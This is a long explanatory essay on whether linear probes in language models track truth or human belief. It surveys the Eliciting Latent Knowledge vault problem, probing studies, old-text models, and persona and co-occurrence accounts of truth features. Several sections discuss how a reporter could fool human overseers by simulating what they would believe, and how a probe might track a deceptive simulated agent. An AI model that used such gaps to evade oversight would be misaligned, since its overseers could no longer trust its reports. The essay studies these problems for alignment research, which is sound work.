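# Do language models trained on human text represent what is true or what humans believe?

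## The worry and the terms needed to state it

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, nearly all of it written by people. Researchers who look inside such networks have found internal signals that separate true statements from false ones. Those signals may track what is true, or they may track what people believe, since people tend to write what they believe. The two agree for most statements. They differ only where people are mistaken or ignorant, which is where a reliable signal of truth would be most useful.

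From the early 1920s until 1956, biologists believed that a human cell contains 48 chromosomes. According to Ferguson-Smith's *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (2015), de Winiwarter counted 47 in cells from the testis and 48 in cells from the ovary in 1912. In 1921 Painter found the Y chromosome, which de Winiwarter had missed. He settled on 48 for both sexes, although he noted in 1923 that his best cells showed only 46. At least 40 studies over the next 33 years also reported 48. Then Tjio and Levan used a technique that spread the chromosomes of dividing cells in a single plane, and counted the correct number, 46.

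Several groups have built old-text models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a cutoff of 1913, when de Winiwarter's counts were a year old. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on old-text models of Polish, lists the Ranke-4B family, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and *Chronologic* (2026), which measures how well models represent the past, includes the 13-billion-parameter Talkie-1930. A model with a 1946 cutoff would very likely answer 48 if asked how many chromosomes human cells contain. Its internal representation of the sentence "human cells contain 48 chromosomes" is harder to guess, because its training text contains dozens of counts of 48 and perhaps also Painter's remark about his best cells.

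### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The worry comes from a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed in *Eliciting latent knowledge* about a system that predicts video rather than text. In their example, a vault guards a diamond with too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate by hand. A learned predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest. But some action sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage then looks as good as footage of a safe diamond.

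The predictor has to represent the tampering internally to predict such footage correctly, because the tampering determines what the camera shows. In a talk also titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano explained more generally that a network develops hidden knowledge when that knowledge helps it reach a low loss, the error score that training reduces. For instance, a video model may compute the positions and velocities of objects to predict the next frame.

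Christiano and colleagues want to extract that knowledge by asking questions. They add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which draws on the same internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The owner trains the reporter on scenarios simple enough that people are sure of the answer, and hopes it will also answer honestly in scenarios that people cannot follow.

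Two different reporters would pass this training. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A direct translator uses the predictor's variables to find the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. A human simulator ignores the predictor's variables and uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, then gives that as its answer.

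The human simulator and the direct translator get the same score because a reporter's loss depends only on its answers and the labels. People provide the labels for scenarios they judge correctly. In those scenarios a person's beliefs would match the facts, so both reporters give the same answer to every question. If the labellers sometimes err, the human simulator reproduces their errors and scores better than the direct translator.

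Better labels only partly solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider a trusted operator who deliberately tampers with the vault by exploiting one of a hundred software flaws, then labels the footage. An observer who thinks of the wrong flaws will miss the tampering, so a reporter that imitates this observer now scores worse in training. But a reporter could still score well by imitating a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. None of this proves that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, and they say it is unclear which of the two reporters ordinary training would find.

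### Pretraining, activations and probes

A language model gets its knowledge from pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of mostly human-written text. For a text of N tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the quantity to minimise is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

that is, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that has had no other training is a base model. Developers usually go on to post-training, such as instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant.

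An invented example shows what this objective rewards. Suppose that in 100 passages from the 1930s, the words "a human cell contains" are followed by "forty-eight" 98 times and by "forty-six" twice, and treat each number as one token. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 has an average loss on that token of about 0.10, using natural logarithms. A model that reverses the probabilities, favouring the correct number, forty-six, has a loss of about 3.83. EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concludes more generally that pretraining is not aligned with telling the truth, because humans often say false things and the most likely continuation of a text need not be true.

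That determines what a well-trained model will write after those words, but not how it computes the answer. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a series of layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. To study how a model represents a whole sentence, researchers commonly use the vector at the last token, because it can incorporate information from every token before it.

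A probe is a small classifier that reads some property off an activation. The usual form is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the probability that the probe gives to the sentence being true. The researcher runs the model on a few hundred or a few thousand sentences with known labels, and fits w and b so that p is high for the true ones and low for the false ones. The model stays unchanged. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a sentence's activation lies. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compute the direction simply by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones.

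Probes are so weak that what they find must largely be in the network already. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this on Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-8B, using true and false statements about classes of animals. They scored four kinds of probe by the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. All four scored 1.0 on the pretrained network, but only 0.50 to 0.58, close to guessing, on a copy with random parameters. So pretraining gives the model a truth-like feature, meaning an internal signal that separates statements commonly labelled true from those labelled false. Pretraining could favour such a feature because separating true from false can lower the loss on later tokens, as Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show in a small model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*.

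### Where human belief enters

A probe on a language model is a very simple reporter. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) restates the vault problem as a search for patterns in a model's activations that track the true state of the world even where the model's output does not. The vault problem does not carry over perfectly to language models, and the difference makes matters worse.

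In the vault, only the reporter learns from human judgement. The predictor learns from camera footage, which shows that a stolen diamond is missing whether or not anyone has noticed the theft, as long as nobody interferes with the camera. A language model is instead trained on human statements, so human belief enters first when pretraining shapes the activations and again when a researcher labels the probe's training examples according to what people now believe. This can go wrong in two ways. The activations may contain separate signals for truth and for human belief, and the probe may pick up the one for belief. Or the activations may contain nothing beyond human belief, in which case no choice of labels or probe will help.

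A human simulator is also easier to learn here. In the vault, the reporter would have to reconstruct a person's reasoning from the footage by itself, which a linear probe could not do. But representing what people believe helps a network predict what they write, so a language model may already have learned such a representation in pretraining, and the probe would only need to read it out.

Collin Burns stated the worry this way in 2022, the year he and three colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, a way of finding truth-like features without labelled examples. He guessed that the language models of the time represented only, very roughly, "what a human would say is true", though he was explicit that his paper had not tested this. Such a feature is useful for predicting human text, so its presence is unsurprising. He expected far more capable models to also represent what they themselves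 take to be true. But a model that still predicts human text would presumably keep the first feature too, and a search for truth-like features might return that one instead. He also sketched a way to tell the two apart, using questions that no human can answer.

Later researchers who use probes concede much the same about their own results. Marks and Tegmark write that they cannot separate truth from common belief because their statements are simple and uncontroversial. Bao and colleagues think their probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective fact.

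One simpler explanation, that probes merely register how probable a piece of text is, looks doubtful. Marks and Tegmark included negated statements to test it. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model they studied rates "France" as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. Across their negated statements about Spanish translations, probability and truth correlate at −0.89. Probes they trained on the probability of text did worse than chance on such data. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) still lists likelihood as a possible confound for its truth probes, which it applies to falsehoods that people believed in a past era, a harder kind of statement.

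### Four things a truth-like feature could track

"Truth or human belief" is too coarse a choice for what follows. A truth-like feature could track any of four things.

- The truth is what is in fact the case.
- The model's best estimate is the answer best supported by all the information that the model has absorbed, whoever believes it.
- Human consensus is what well-informed people at a given time generally believe.
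- The speaker's belief is what the particular author or character of a text believes.

The word "estimate" in the definition above leaves open whether language models have beliefs at all. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* that this is largely an empirical question. The definition also does not guarantee that any activation carries the best estimate. Burns raised this as a separate difficulty, because a model could have learned enough to answer a question and still never compute whether a given English sentence about it is true.

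The speaker's belief should be treated as a separate candidate because a language model continues texts by all sorts of authors, and predicting the next line well depends on what the author thinks. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests whether probes still recover a post-trained model's "default belief" when the model plays a character who contradicts the facts. The paper defines default belief as the stance that the ordinary assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and checks it by sampling five answers to each question. The study discards every question on which the assistant's answer differs from the accepted facts, which is sensible for research on lying. As a result, the truth and the default belief agree on every remaining question, so the experiment can distinguish the speaker's belief from the other three candidates but cannot distinguish those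 three from one another.

The four candidates can assign different probabilities to the same claim about the chromosome count. Suppose that a model with a 1946 cutoff reads the sentence "a man's cells contain 48 chromosomes" in an article by de Winiwarter, who held that men have 47. The sentence is false. By the consensus of 1946 it is almost certainly true, and the speaker, de Winiwarter, rejects it. The model's best estimate might be somewhere in between, if the training text included the many counts of 48, Painter's remark, and enough about laboratory technique to suggest why crowded chromosomes are easy to miscount. The table gives the probability that each candidate would assign to the sentence, and to the same sentence with 46 in place of 48. The numbers are invented, except for the zero and the one in the first row.

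| What the feature tracks | "48 chromosomes" | "46 chromosomes" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 |
| Model's best estimate | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Human consensus in 1946 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Speaker's belief (de Winiwarter) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe that tracked the truth and a probe that tracked de Winiwarter's beliefs would give almost the same reading on the first sentence. The second sentence is needed to tell them apart. Researchers therefore need a disagreement set, a collection of test statements on which the truth and some named human belief differ, rather than one striking example.

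No probe can reliably reach the first row of the table. The true answer affects the model only through the training text, which fixes the parameters. The parameters and the sentence together fix the activation h, which fixes the probe's output p. Each step can lose information about the true answer T but cannot add any, so I(T; p) ≤ I(T; h), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The exception is a probe whose training labels reveal the answer, as modern labels about chromosomes would. Otherwise, a probe can reach at most the model's best estimate, and it matches the truth only where the text contained enough information to get the answer right.

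In the opening example, if a probe on a 1946 model marked "48 chromosomes" as true, that would be weak evidence that the probe tracks human consensus, because 48 may also have been the best estimate anyone could draw from the text of 1946. If the probe favoured 46, that would be much stronger evidence that it tracks something other than consensus, since hardly anyone then believed 46. Distinguishing consensus from the best estimate requires statements that people got wrong even though their text contained enough evidence to get them right.

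## Whether predicting human text requires more than modelling human belief

Statements that people got wrong despite good evidence can reveal a model's best estimate only if the model has formed one. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that casts doubt on contrast-consistent search, proposed that methods which search for knowledge without labelled examples will continue to have trouble distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. In an online discussion of the paper, Roger Dearnaley argued that a base model never forms a best estimate, and he doubted that it has any knowledge of its own to find.

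### The case that a base model contains only human simulators

Dearnaley argued that pretraining rewards a model for matching whatever process produced its text, and that people produced nearly all of it. He concluded that a search inside a base model can find only human simulators, "all the way down". A direct translator would need a body of knowledge that belongs to the model rather than to the people it imitates, and he saw no reason for pretraining to create one. He allowed that something like it might arise later, when developers use reinforcement learning to make the model play one consistent, honest assistant.

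Dearnaley did expect a base model to contain something close to knowledge. Because writers disagree, a model trained to predict all of them could first compute a pooled opinion on a question and then adjust it for the writer at hand. To continue an essay by someone who thinks the Earth is flat, for example, it might retrieve the common opinion that the Earth is round and then change the answer to suit the essay. He described the pooled opinion as a Bayesian average of everyone's opinions, and guessed that the model computes it about halfway through its layers and adjusts it in later ones. If he is right, a probe would detect something like human consensus in the middle layers and the writer's belief in the later layers.

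Part of Dearnaley's claim depends on what counts as a human simulator. He used the term more broadly than Christiano and colleagues, for any process involving people that puts text on the internet. His examples included an author working with editors and reviewers, a Wikipedia community that revises a page over the years, and a fictional character shared by several authors. This broad definition makes his claim easier to defend but less worrying. Reviewers catch mistakes, so a process that includes them can produce statements more accurate than the author's initial belief. A laboratory also fits the definition, and a model could not simulate one well without representing what happens in the experiments as well as what the scientists expected.

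### Reality inside the text

One participant in the discussion objected that a base model would predict text better if it could detect when a character makes false claims, because it could then predict more false claims from that character. Dearnaley asked what "false" meant here. A model might detect that a claim contradicts the pooled opinion, but if that opinion is itself wrong, the error could be detected only from the training text and what can be inferred from it.

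Another participant answered that a model can learn a concept of reality from human text because the concept helps it predict what comes next. The people in a text may all be wrong about something, and the text will often still describe what happened to them. The participant gave the example of a story in which a mother bakes cookies and her children all say they want to eat them in the kitchen, not knowing that their father has already eaten them. A model that represents the cookies as gone can better predict what the children will see when they go in.

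Developmental psychologists call this kind of story a false-belief task. All the children expect cookies, so a model that relied on their pooled opinion would predict that they find cookies. The participant reported that GPT-4 continued the story with the children finding none, and perhaps asking where the cookies went or baking more. This is only weak evidence about base models, because GPT-4 had been through post-training. But a base model also has to predict what happens to characters with false beliefs whenever its training text includes such a story.

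The example does not refute Dearnaley by itself, because only the children are mistaken. The story's author knows that the cookies are gone and has told the reader. A model could therefore predict the ending correctly by tracking the author's beliefs, which are also human beliefs. The story gives a model a reason to separate a character's belief from the facts of the story, but not to separate human consensus from the truth.

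The participant had anticipated a reply like this. A model could learn a separate notion of what storytellers believe for every genre and every story inside a story, but that would be hard to learn and would predict badly. It would be simpler to keep one representation of reality and store each fiction as a few departures from it. Even fantasy novels break only a few rules, and in most of them water is still wet and fire still burns. This is a good reason to expect one shared representation, but that representation could just as well be the writers' common picture of the world. Two novelists of the 1930s who mentioned the number of human chromosomes would both have written 48 instead of 46, and a model trained on their books would have had no reason to treat 48 as a departure from reality.

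In response, Dearnaley conceded that "averaged" had been the wrong word and that the process would be closer to Bayesian reasoning over the training text. He accepted that if the text holds enough evidence for a fact, and the fact helps to predict tokens, a large enough model could discover it "regardless of whether any human already has". He thought this would probably be easier where some people had already found the fact and written about it. If so, a base model's best estimate could differ from human consensus, for example by pooling the reports of many writers whose errors are independent.

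Dearnaley still doubted that anyone could find such an estimate. He pictured a base model as a toolkit of pieces of a world model, with some ability to work out when each applies. Some pieces are facts, and others are shared beliefs, for which his examples were Catholic theology and vampire lore. Predicting a horror novel requires the information that sunlight harms vampires, just as predicting a chemistry textbook requires the boiling point of water. Both pieces are widely shared and useful in the right context, and he saw no reason why the network should store them in recognisably different ways. Researchers might have to find the circuitry that detects a vampire story before they could tell the fact from the shared belief.

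He thought that, with luck, facts that apply almost everywhere might sit in different layers from claims that apply only in some contexts. But that would separate general claims from specialised ones, rather than truth from human belief. The boiling point of water depends on air pressure, and the side of the road people drive on depends on the country. A probe for widely applicable claims would miss truths like these, and it would also pick up errors that people repeat in every context.

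Sebastian Farquhar, the paper's first-named author, raised a further difficulty in the same exchange by asking whether modelling non-human entities, such as imaginary beings from shared fictions or machines that people deal with, could also help a model predict what people write. He also asked whether a model could combine concepts to simulate an entity that never appeared in its training text. Dearnaley agreed that it could, though the simulation might not be accurate.

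If so, a probe could mistake something other than human belief for the model's best estimate. The DeepMind researchers pointed out that a simulated entity may know as much as the model does. Their example was a much more capable system that imagines an agent almost identical to itself but wrong about one question. A system might do this because working out what would follow if it were wrong is a useful way to reason. A probe that tracked the imagined agent would pass every test except the one question its user cared about. The DeepMind researchers thought it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of others, but after some effort they could not find a way to search for the difference.

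### When belief screens off the world

Whether prediction rewards a model for tracking the world depends on how the world influences the text. The simplest picture is a chain:

world → evidence → belief → text

Human cells normally have 46 chromosomes, but biologists who examined crowded clumps of them on microscope slides believed there were 48, and wrote that number down. A language model receives only what they wrote. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) makes the general point that what people write depends on facts, events, goals and beliefs outside the text as well as on the preceding words, while training shows a model only the continuations that people happened to write.

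Let S be the state of the world, B the writer's belief about it, and X the next word. If the world affects the word only through the belief, then

p(X | B, S) = p(X | B)

In that case belief screens off the world, meaning that once a predictor knows what the writer believes, also knowing the truth does not help it predict the next word. I(X; S | B) is the information that the state S adds about the word X when the belief B is already known. This quantity, which is zero under screening-off, is also the largest average reduction in loss that a model could get by tracking the state in addition to the belief.

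In practice a model is seldom given the writer's belief and has to infer it. Facts about the world can help, because they are among the causes of the belief. Suppose a recipe writer leaves an egg in boiling water for twelve minutes. A model that infers that the yolk is now hard can predict that the writer will describe it as hard. So a model may represent the world in order to infer a belief, even when the world would add nothing to the prediction once the belief was known. But this works only where people's beliefs respond to the facts. If everyone would have believed that a number was 48 whatever its true value, the true value does not help to predict their belief, and training does not reward a model for working it out.

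Some text escapes the chain, because the world affects the words without first passing through what the writer believed.

| Kind of text | How the world reaches the page | How belief can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | An observer copies a reading from an instrument | Observers discard readings that they take for errors |
| Logs | A machine writes the entries | People choose what the machine records |
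| Program output | A computer runs the code and prints the result | People may post only the runs that worked |
| Reported outcomes | An event happens after people have said what they expect | The reporter may misunderstand the event |
| Later corrections | New evidence changes what people write | The correction is also a belief and may be wrong |

The last column matters because few kinds of text are completely independent of what people believe. Even a chromosome count can depend on belief, because a biologist looking at a crowded clump has to decide whether two dark shapes are one chromosome or two, and expecting 48 could influence the decision. Expectations are less likely to affect a reading that a machine prints.

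Ordinary text also contains a lot of information about how the world works. *Quick thoughts on language models* (2023) gives the example of gravity. People have written about dropped objects falling, about what happens to them on the Moon or on the International Space Station, and about Newton's mechanics and general relativity. A model that learns what these texts have in common can learn how gravity works in a fairly general way. But the writers mostly understood gravity too, so a model with an accurate picture of falling objects might have learned it from the world's effects on the text or simply from what people believe.

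*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) compares training on next-token prediction with the way a human brain learns to predict its senses. The best way to predict what a tiger will look and sound like is to know about tigers, so learning to predict gives the brain a model of the world. The comparison supports the idea that training on prediction can produce knowledge, but it is weaker where people are wrong, because the brain and the language model get different feedback. Someone with a mistaken idea of tigers may be corrected by meeting one, whereas a language model is trained on what somebody wrote afterwards. If the writer misunderstood what happened, the model scores better by predicting the misunderstanding.

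### How much the loss rewards tracking the state

An invented example shows how much prediction improves when a model tracks more than belief. In every story in a large collection, a character looks for an object where they expect to find it. The object is there in 80% of the stories. In the other 20%, somebody has taken it, which the reader learns from an earlier sentence. The model has to predict a single token for the outcome, either "found" or "missing".

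One predictor takes the character's word for it and always gives "found" a probability of 0.99. Its average loss on the outcome is

−0.8 ln 0.99 − 0.2 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.93 nats

where a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms. A better predictor also tracks only the character's belief, but has learned how often such beliefs are right. It gives "found" a probability of 0.8 every time, and its loss is

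−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50 nats

No predictor that ignores the object's location can do better than this, because the belief is the same in all the stories. A third predictor uses the earlier sentence to track the object and gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.99, so its loss is 0.01 nats. Tracking the object therefore reduces the loss by about 0.50 nats per outcome.

This is a large gain on one token, but training minimises the average loss over all tokens. If one token in 100,000 is an outcome of this kind, the average loss falls by only 0.000005 nats. A network has a limited number of parameters, and learning other patterns uses them too. But keeping track of where things are helps with other predictions in many kinds of text, so it should reduce the average loss by much more than this example suggests.

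The gain also depends on how often the text describes the outcome. If only a fraction r of the stories go on to describe the search, tracking the object lowers the average loss by 0.50r nats per story. At r = 0, every story ends before the character looks, with the character still talking as if the object were there, so both of the better predictors have the same loss. Training on these stories then does not favour separating the state from the belief. A model that had learned from other stories to track objects might still do so here, but that would depend on how the network generalises, and the loss on these stories would not show whether it had.

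The model gains the 0.50 nats by knowing more than the character, but it usually gains much less by knowing more than the author. Suppose the texts are scientific papers whose authors predict an effect, and the effect appears in 80% of them. The authors did not know the result when they designed the study, so nothing in the methods section reveals it, but there may be clues, such as a small sample. If the clues divide the papers into two equal groups, and the effect fails to appear in 10% of one group and 30% of the other, a model that uses the clues has an average loss of about 0.47 nats, against 0.50 for a model that ignores them. The gain is 0.03 nats, about a fifteenth of the gain from keeping track of the object.

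Pretraining does reward a model for working out what a text's writers did not yet believe, as long as the text later records the result, but the reward can be small. Pretraining gives no direct reward for answering a question if no text has recorded the answer yet. A model trained only on text up to 1946 would have received almost no reward for working out that human cells contain 46 chromosomes.

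### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

The scientific papers are an instance of a broader argument. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a predictor may need more ability than the person whose text it predicts. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer of "3127, 53, 59" only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right is given 3127 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest. A journalist can write down what happened yesterday, but a model predicting the article would need to have foreseen it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) uses the same argument to dispute the idea that language models can't become much cleverer than the cleverest people who wrote their training text.

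Predicting the list of primes requires a skill that its writer did not need. But the writer knew the factors, so a model of the writer's knowledge would contain the same answer as a model of arithmetic. News reports and results sections are more relevant to whether language models represent truth or belief, because the outcomes they report may have contradicted what everyone believed beforehand.

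Yudkowsky also distinguishes imitating human errors from predicting them. An actress who plays a particular person may be able to guess which mistakes that person would make, but she would not necessarily make them herself. Predicting an arithmetic error could require knowing what is true. Suppose a pupil who forgets to carry is adding 47 and 38. To predict the pupil's answer of 75, a model has to work out that 7 and 8 make 15 and then leave out the carried 1, so it does most of the calculation that gives the correct answer, 85. But many errors can be predicted without such a calculation. A model can predict that a 1930s textbook will give the number of human chromosomes as 48 just by remembering that such textbooks do.

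In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human. A commenter on the essay objects that human brains also learn partly by reducing errors in predicting sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting text perfectly. On this view, comparing a perfect score on one task with an ordinary person's performance on the other is misleading. A related objection is that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss that a real network, with limited size and computing time, will reach. Yudkowsky himself did not expect GPT models to factorise large numbers in a single step.

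His defenders reply that the argument needs only the weaker claim that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. That claim survives both objections, and it shows that human belief does not strictly limit what pretraining rewards. But it does not justify the essay's title. One reviewer complained that the title makes a claim about what GPT models are, while the argument establishes only that their training task is prediction. Similarly, a reward for representing the world separately from human belief does not show that any particular network has done so.

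The title was aimed partly at the simulators account, which also underlies Dearnaley's position. The account comes from *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, janus defines a simulator as a model that has learned to predict the data in a self-supervised dataset, where the right answers come from the data themselves. The data may be language, code, pixels or game states. Such a model can simulate how a text might continue by drawing one token after another from its own predictions.

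One way to write the idea down is as a sum over the possible sources of a text:

p(x | c) = Σₖ p(k | c) p(x | k, c)

Here c is the text so far, x is the next token, and k is a source that could have produced the text. The model estimates how likely each source is and averages the probabilities of x under each source, weighted by those estimates. Suppose a passage has a 90% chance of coming from a 1930s textbook, whose authors would write "forty-eight" 98% of the time, and a 10% chance of coming from a modern textbook, whose authors would almost never write it. The model should then give "forty-eight" a probability of about 0.88.

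This sum has no separate term for the truth, which enters only through sources whose text depends on it. Those sources need not be people, and could include a weather station or a computer running a program. Dearnaley's claim that a base model contains only human simulators therefore depends on the further premise that the sources behind the training text add nothing to what people believe. That premise is false for logs, program output and unexpected results.

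Critics of the simulators account object that it redescribes the training task without explaining what happens inside the network. They compare it to a method for predicting the moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games such as chess and Go. The method is to pick some promising moves, play the game forward from each, and choose the one most likely to win. This would predict AlphaZero reasonably well, because its training rewarded winning, but it would explain very little about how the network chooses. People who play a role also do a lot of thinking that their character does not, and a network might too.

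A second objection is that language models know more than any living person, so no real writer could be the source they simulate. A defender of the account replied that the objection applies to models after post-training. In his experience, it is hard to get a base model to combine knowledge that no single writer would normally combine, as in a rap about the benefits of donating blood that also reasons carefully about the evidence. The prompt usually has to suggest an author who could have written the text. If he is right, a base model's output stays close to what some plausible writer would produce, however much the model has learned from others.

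Output alone therefore cannot settle the dispute. Another defender imagines a very large model trained only on text by people with an IQ below 80. It would predict their writing with superhuman accuracy but still write like them. If predicting their mistakes required it to work out the right answers first, its activations might contain those answers even though its output almost never did. A model that had instead memorized the mistakes could write exactly the same text without containing the right answers.

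## How a truth signal can form without truth labels

Statements in training text are almost never labeled true or false. Researchers have proposed several ways that telling true statements from false ones could still help a model predict text, and each would produce a truth-like feature that tracks something slightly different.

We can compare these mechanisms by asking how each would handle a false theory that careful authors all accepted. Nineteenth-century physicists had good evidence that light is a wave. Every other wave they knew travelled through some material, so they concluded that light does too and called this invisible, space-filling material the ether. Textbooks taught it as fact. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether and found none, and in 1905 Einstein's special relativity made the ether unnecessary. Suppose an old-text model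 with a cutoff of 1880 reads the sentence "light travels through the ether". A feature that tracked the truth would mark the sentence as false, while one that tracked human consensus would mark it as true. The experiments on these mechanisms used arithmetic, made-up names and modern facts, so they did not test this case directly, and what they imply about it is open to argument.

### Inferring what kind of author wrote the text

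Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn to recognise truthful authors as a group. A health agency and a newspaper write about different things, but both are usually right, and they may share a formal style and agree on many facts. Joshi and colleagues call what such a group shares a persona, and they picture text as the product of two steps:

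persona → author → text

The persona determines which authors are likely, and the author's beliefs and style determine the text. A model that recognises the truthful persona from the start of a passage can predict that the author will also be right about other subjects. Its internal estimate of the persona would then work as a truth-like feature. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a later version of this idea, the Persona Selection Model, in which a post-trained assistant is one persona selected from the many learned in pretraining.

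Joshi and colleagues looked for the persona in Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. They recorded Alpaca's activations while it read each question, let it answer, and used another model to judge whether the answer was truthful. They then trained linear probes to predict that judgment from the question's activations alone. The best probes, at layer 17, reached a weighted F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that a probe finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Probes on the instruction before the question, which was always the same, did no better than chance.

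Joshi and colleagues conclude that Alpaca infers the persona while reading the question, probably from its style or from a false assumption in it. But Alpaca always output its most probable next token, so the question determined the answer, and the activations at the end of the question may already have encoded the answer's first word. They note that "no" is often the correct answer on TruthfulQA, so a probe that detected that the answer would begin with "no" could score above chance without detecting any persona.

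Their second experiment tested whether truthfulness transfers between topics. They fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to the automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the share to 10% and 7%, respectively. The questions are factually unrelated, so the model could not have learned the test answers from the training answers. Fine-tuning on two sets of ordinary questions produced no such gain. However, on 83 questions from a different collection of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error of about 10 points. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may therefore reflect habits that suit that test, such as answering "no". The effect of fine-tuning on false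 answers did clearly transfer to the second collection, lowering the score to 31%.

To control what a model learns from, Joshi and colleagues also trained small four-layer models from scratch on equations. Each equation starts with the name of an invented author. Each operator has two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one at random to count as true. In one version of the data, two of the four authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the other two at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each author was truthful about a different set of operators, so no group of authors was truthful across all of them. Probes trained on half of the operators predicted truthfulness on the other half better in the first version, as the hypothesis requires.

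A further test paired authors with an operator the model had never seen them use. Just before the model answered, one probe recovered the true answer from its activations with 92% to 100% accuracy, and another recovered the false answer with 79% to 96%. Control probes for an unrelated operation reached 45% to 48% and about 25%. The model seems to compute both answers and then pick the one that fits the author, so its activations contain an answer that it doesn't output.

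But the researchers chose at random which meaning counted as true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" after training would not have changed the model. The experiment shows that a model can group authors who agree with one another, but not that it can tell which group is right about the world.

In 1880, the authors who were right about most of physics also wrote confidently about the ether. Suppose that 80% of passages about light come from generally truthful authors, that these authors affirm the ether 99% of the time, and that everyone else affirms it 90% of the time. After reading a denial of the ether, a model should give the author a probability of being truthful of

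(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10) ≈ 0.29

The denial is correct, yet it lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.29. These numbers are invented, but a correct denial will lower the estimate whenever truthful authors hold the false belief more consistently than others do. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept, which is close to human consensus. They also say that, if their hypothesis is right, a model could not generalise to contexts where its training data contained no truthful statements.

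The persona is harder to infer from real text, which does not start with a token that names the author. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, notes that developers usually pretrain on documents without source information, so a model must tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Those features would not help with the ether, because its defenders wrote the formal textbooks.

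### True statements that occur together

Ravfogel and colleagues show that a truth-like feature can form even when true and false text look alike. They assume only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat.

Their toy world contains subjects, such as France, and attributes, such as Paris. Every training example has four tokens:

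x, y, x′, y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, and y and y′ are the attributes that follow them. A fixed table g gives each subject one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise the generator picks both at random from the set A of all attributes. A model that has learned the table can use whether y = g(x) to predict whether y′ = g(x′).

The saving in loss is easy to work out when A is large. A model that makes this check has a loss of almost zero on true examples and ln|A| on false ones, so its average loss on y′ is (1 − ρ) ln|A|. A model that does not check has to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ every time and spread the rest over the other attributes. Its average loss is higher by

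H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The saving is 0.69 nats when half of the examples are true, and still about 0.056 nats when 99% are.

In the simplest version of the model, every token has its own coordinate, so Ravfogel and colleagues could read off how the check works. After the first pair of tokens, the learned weights contribute

v = β₁u[g(x)] − β₂u[y] − α₁e[x] + α₂e[g⁻¹(y)]

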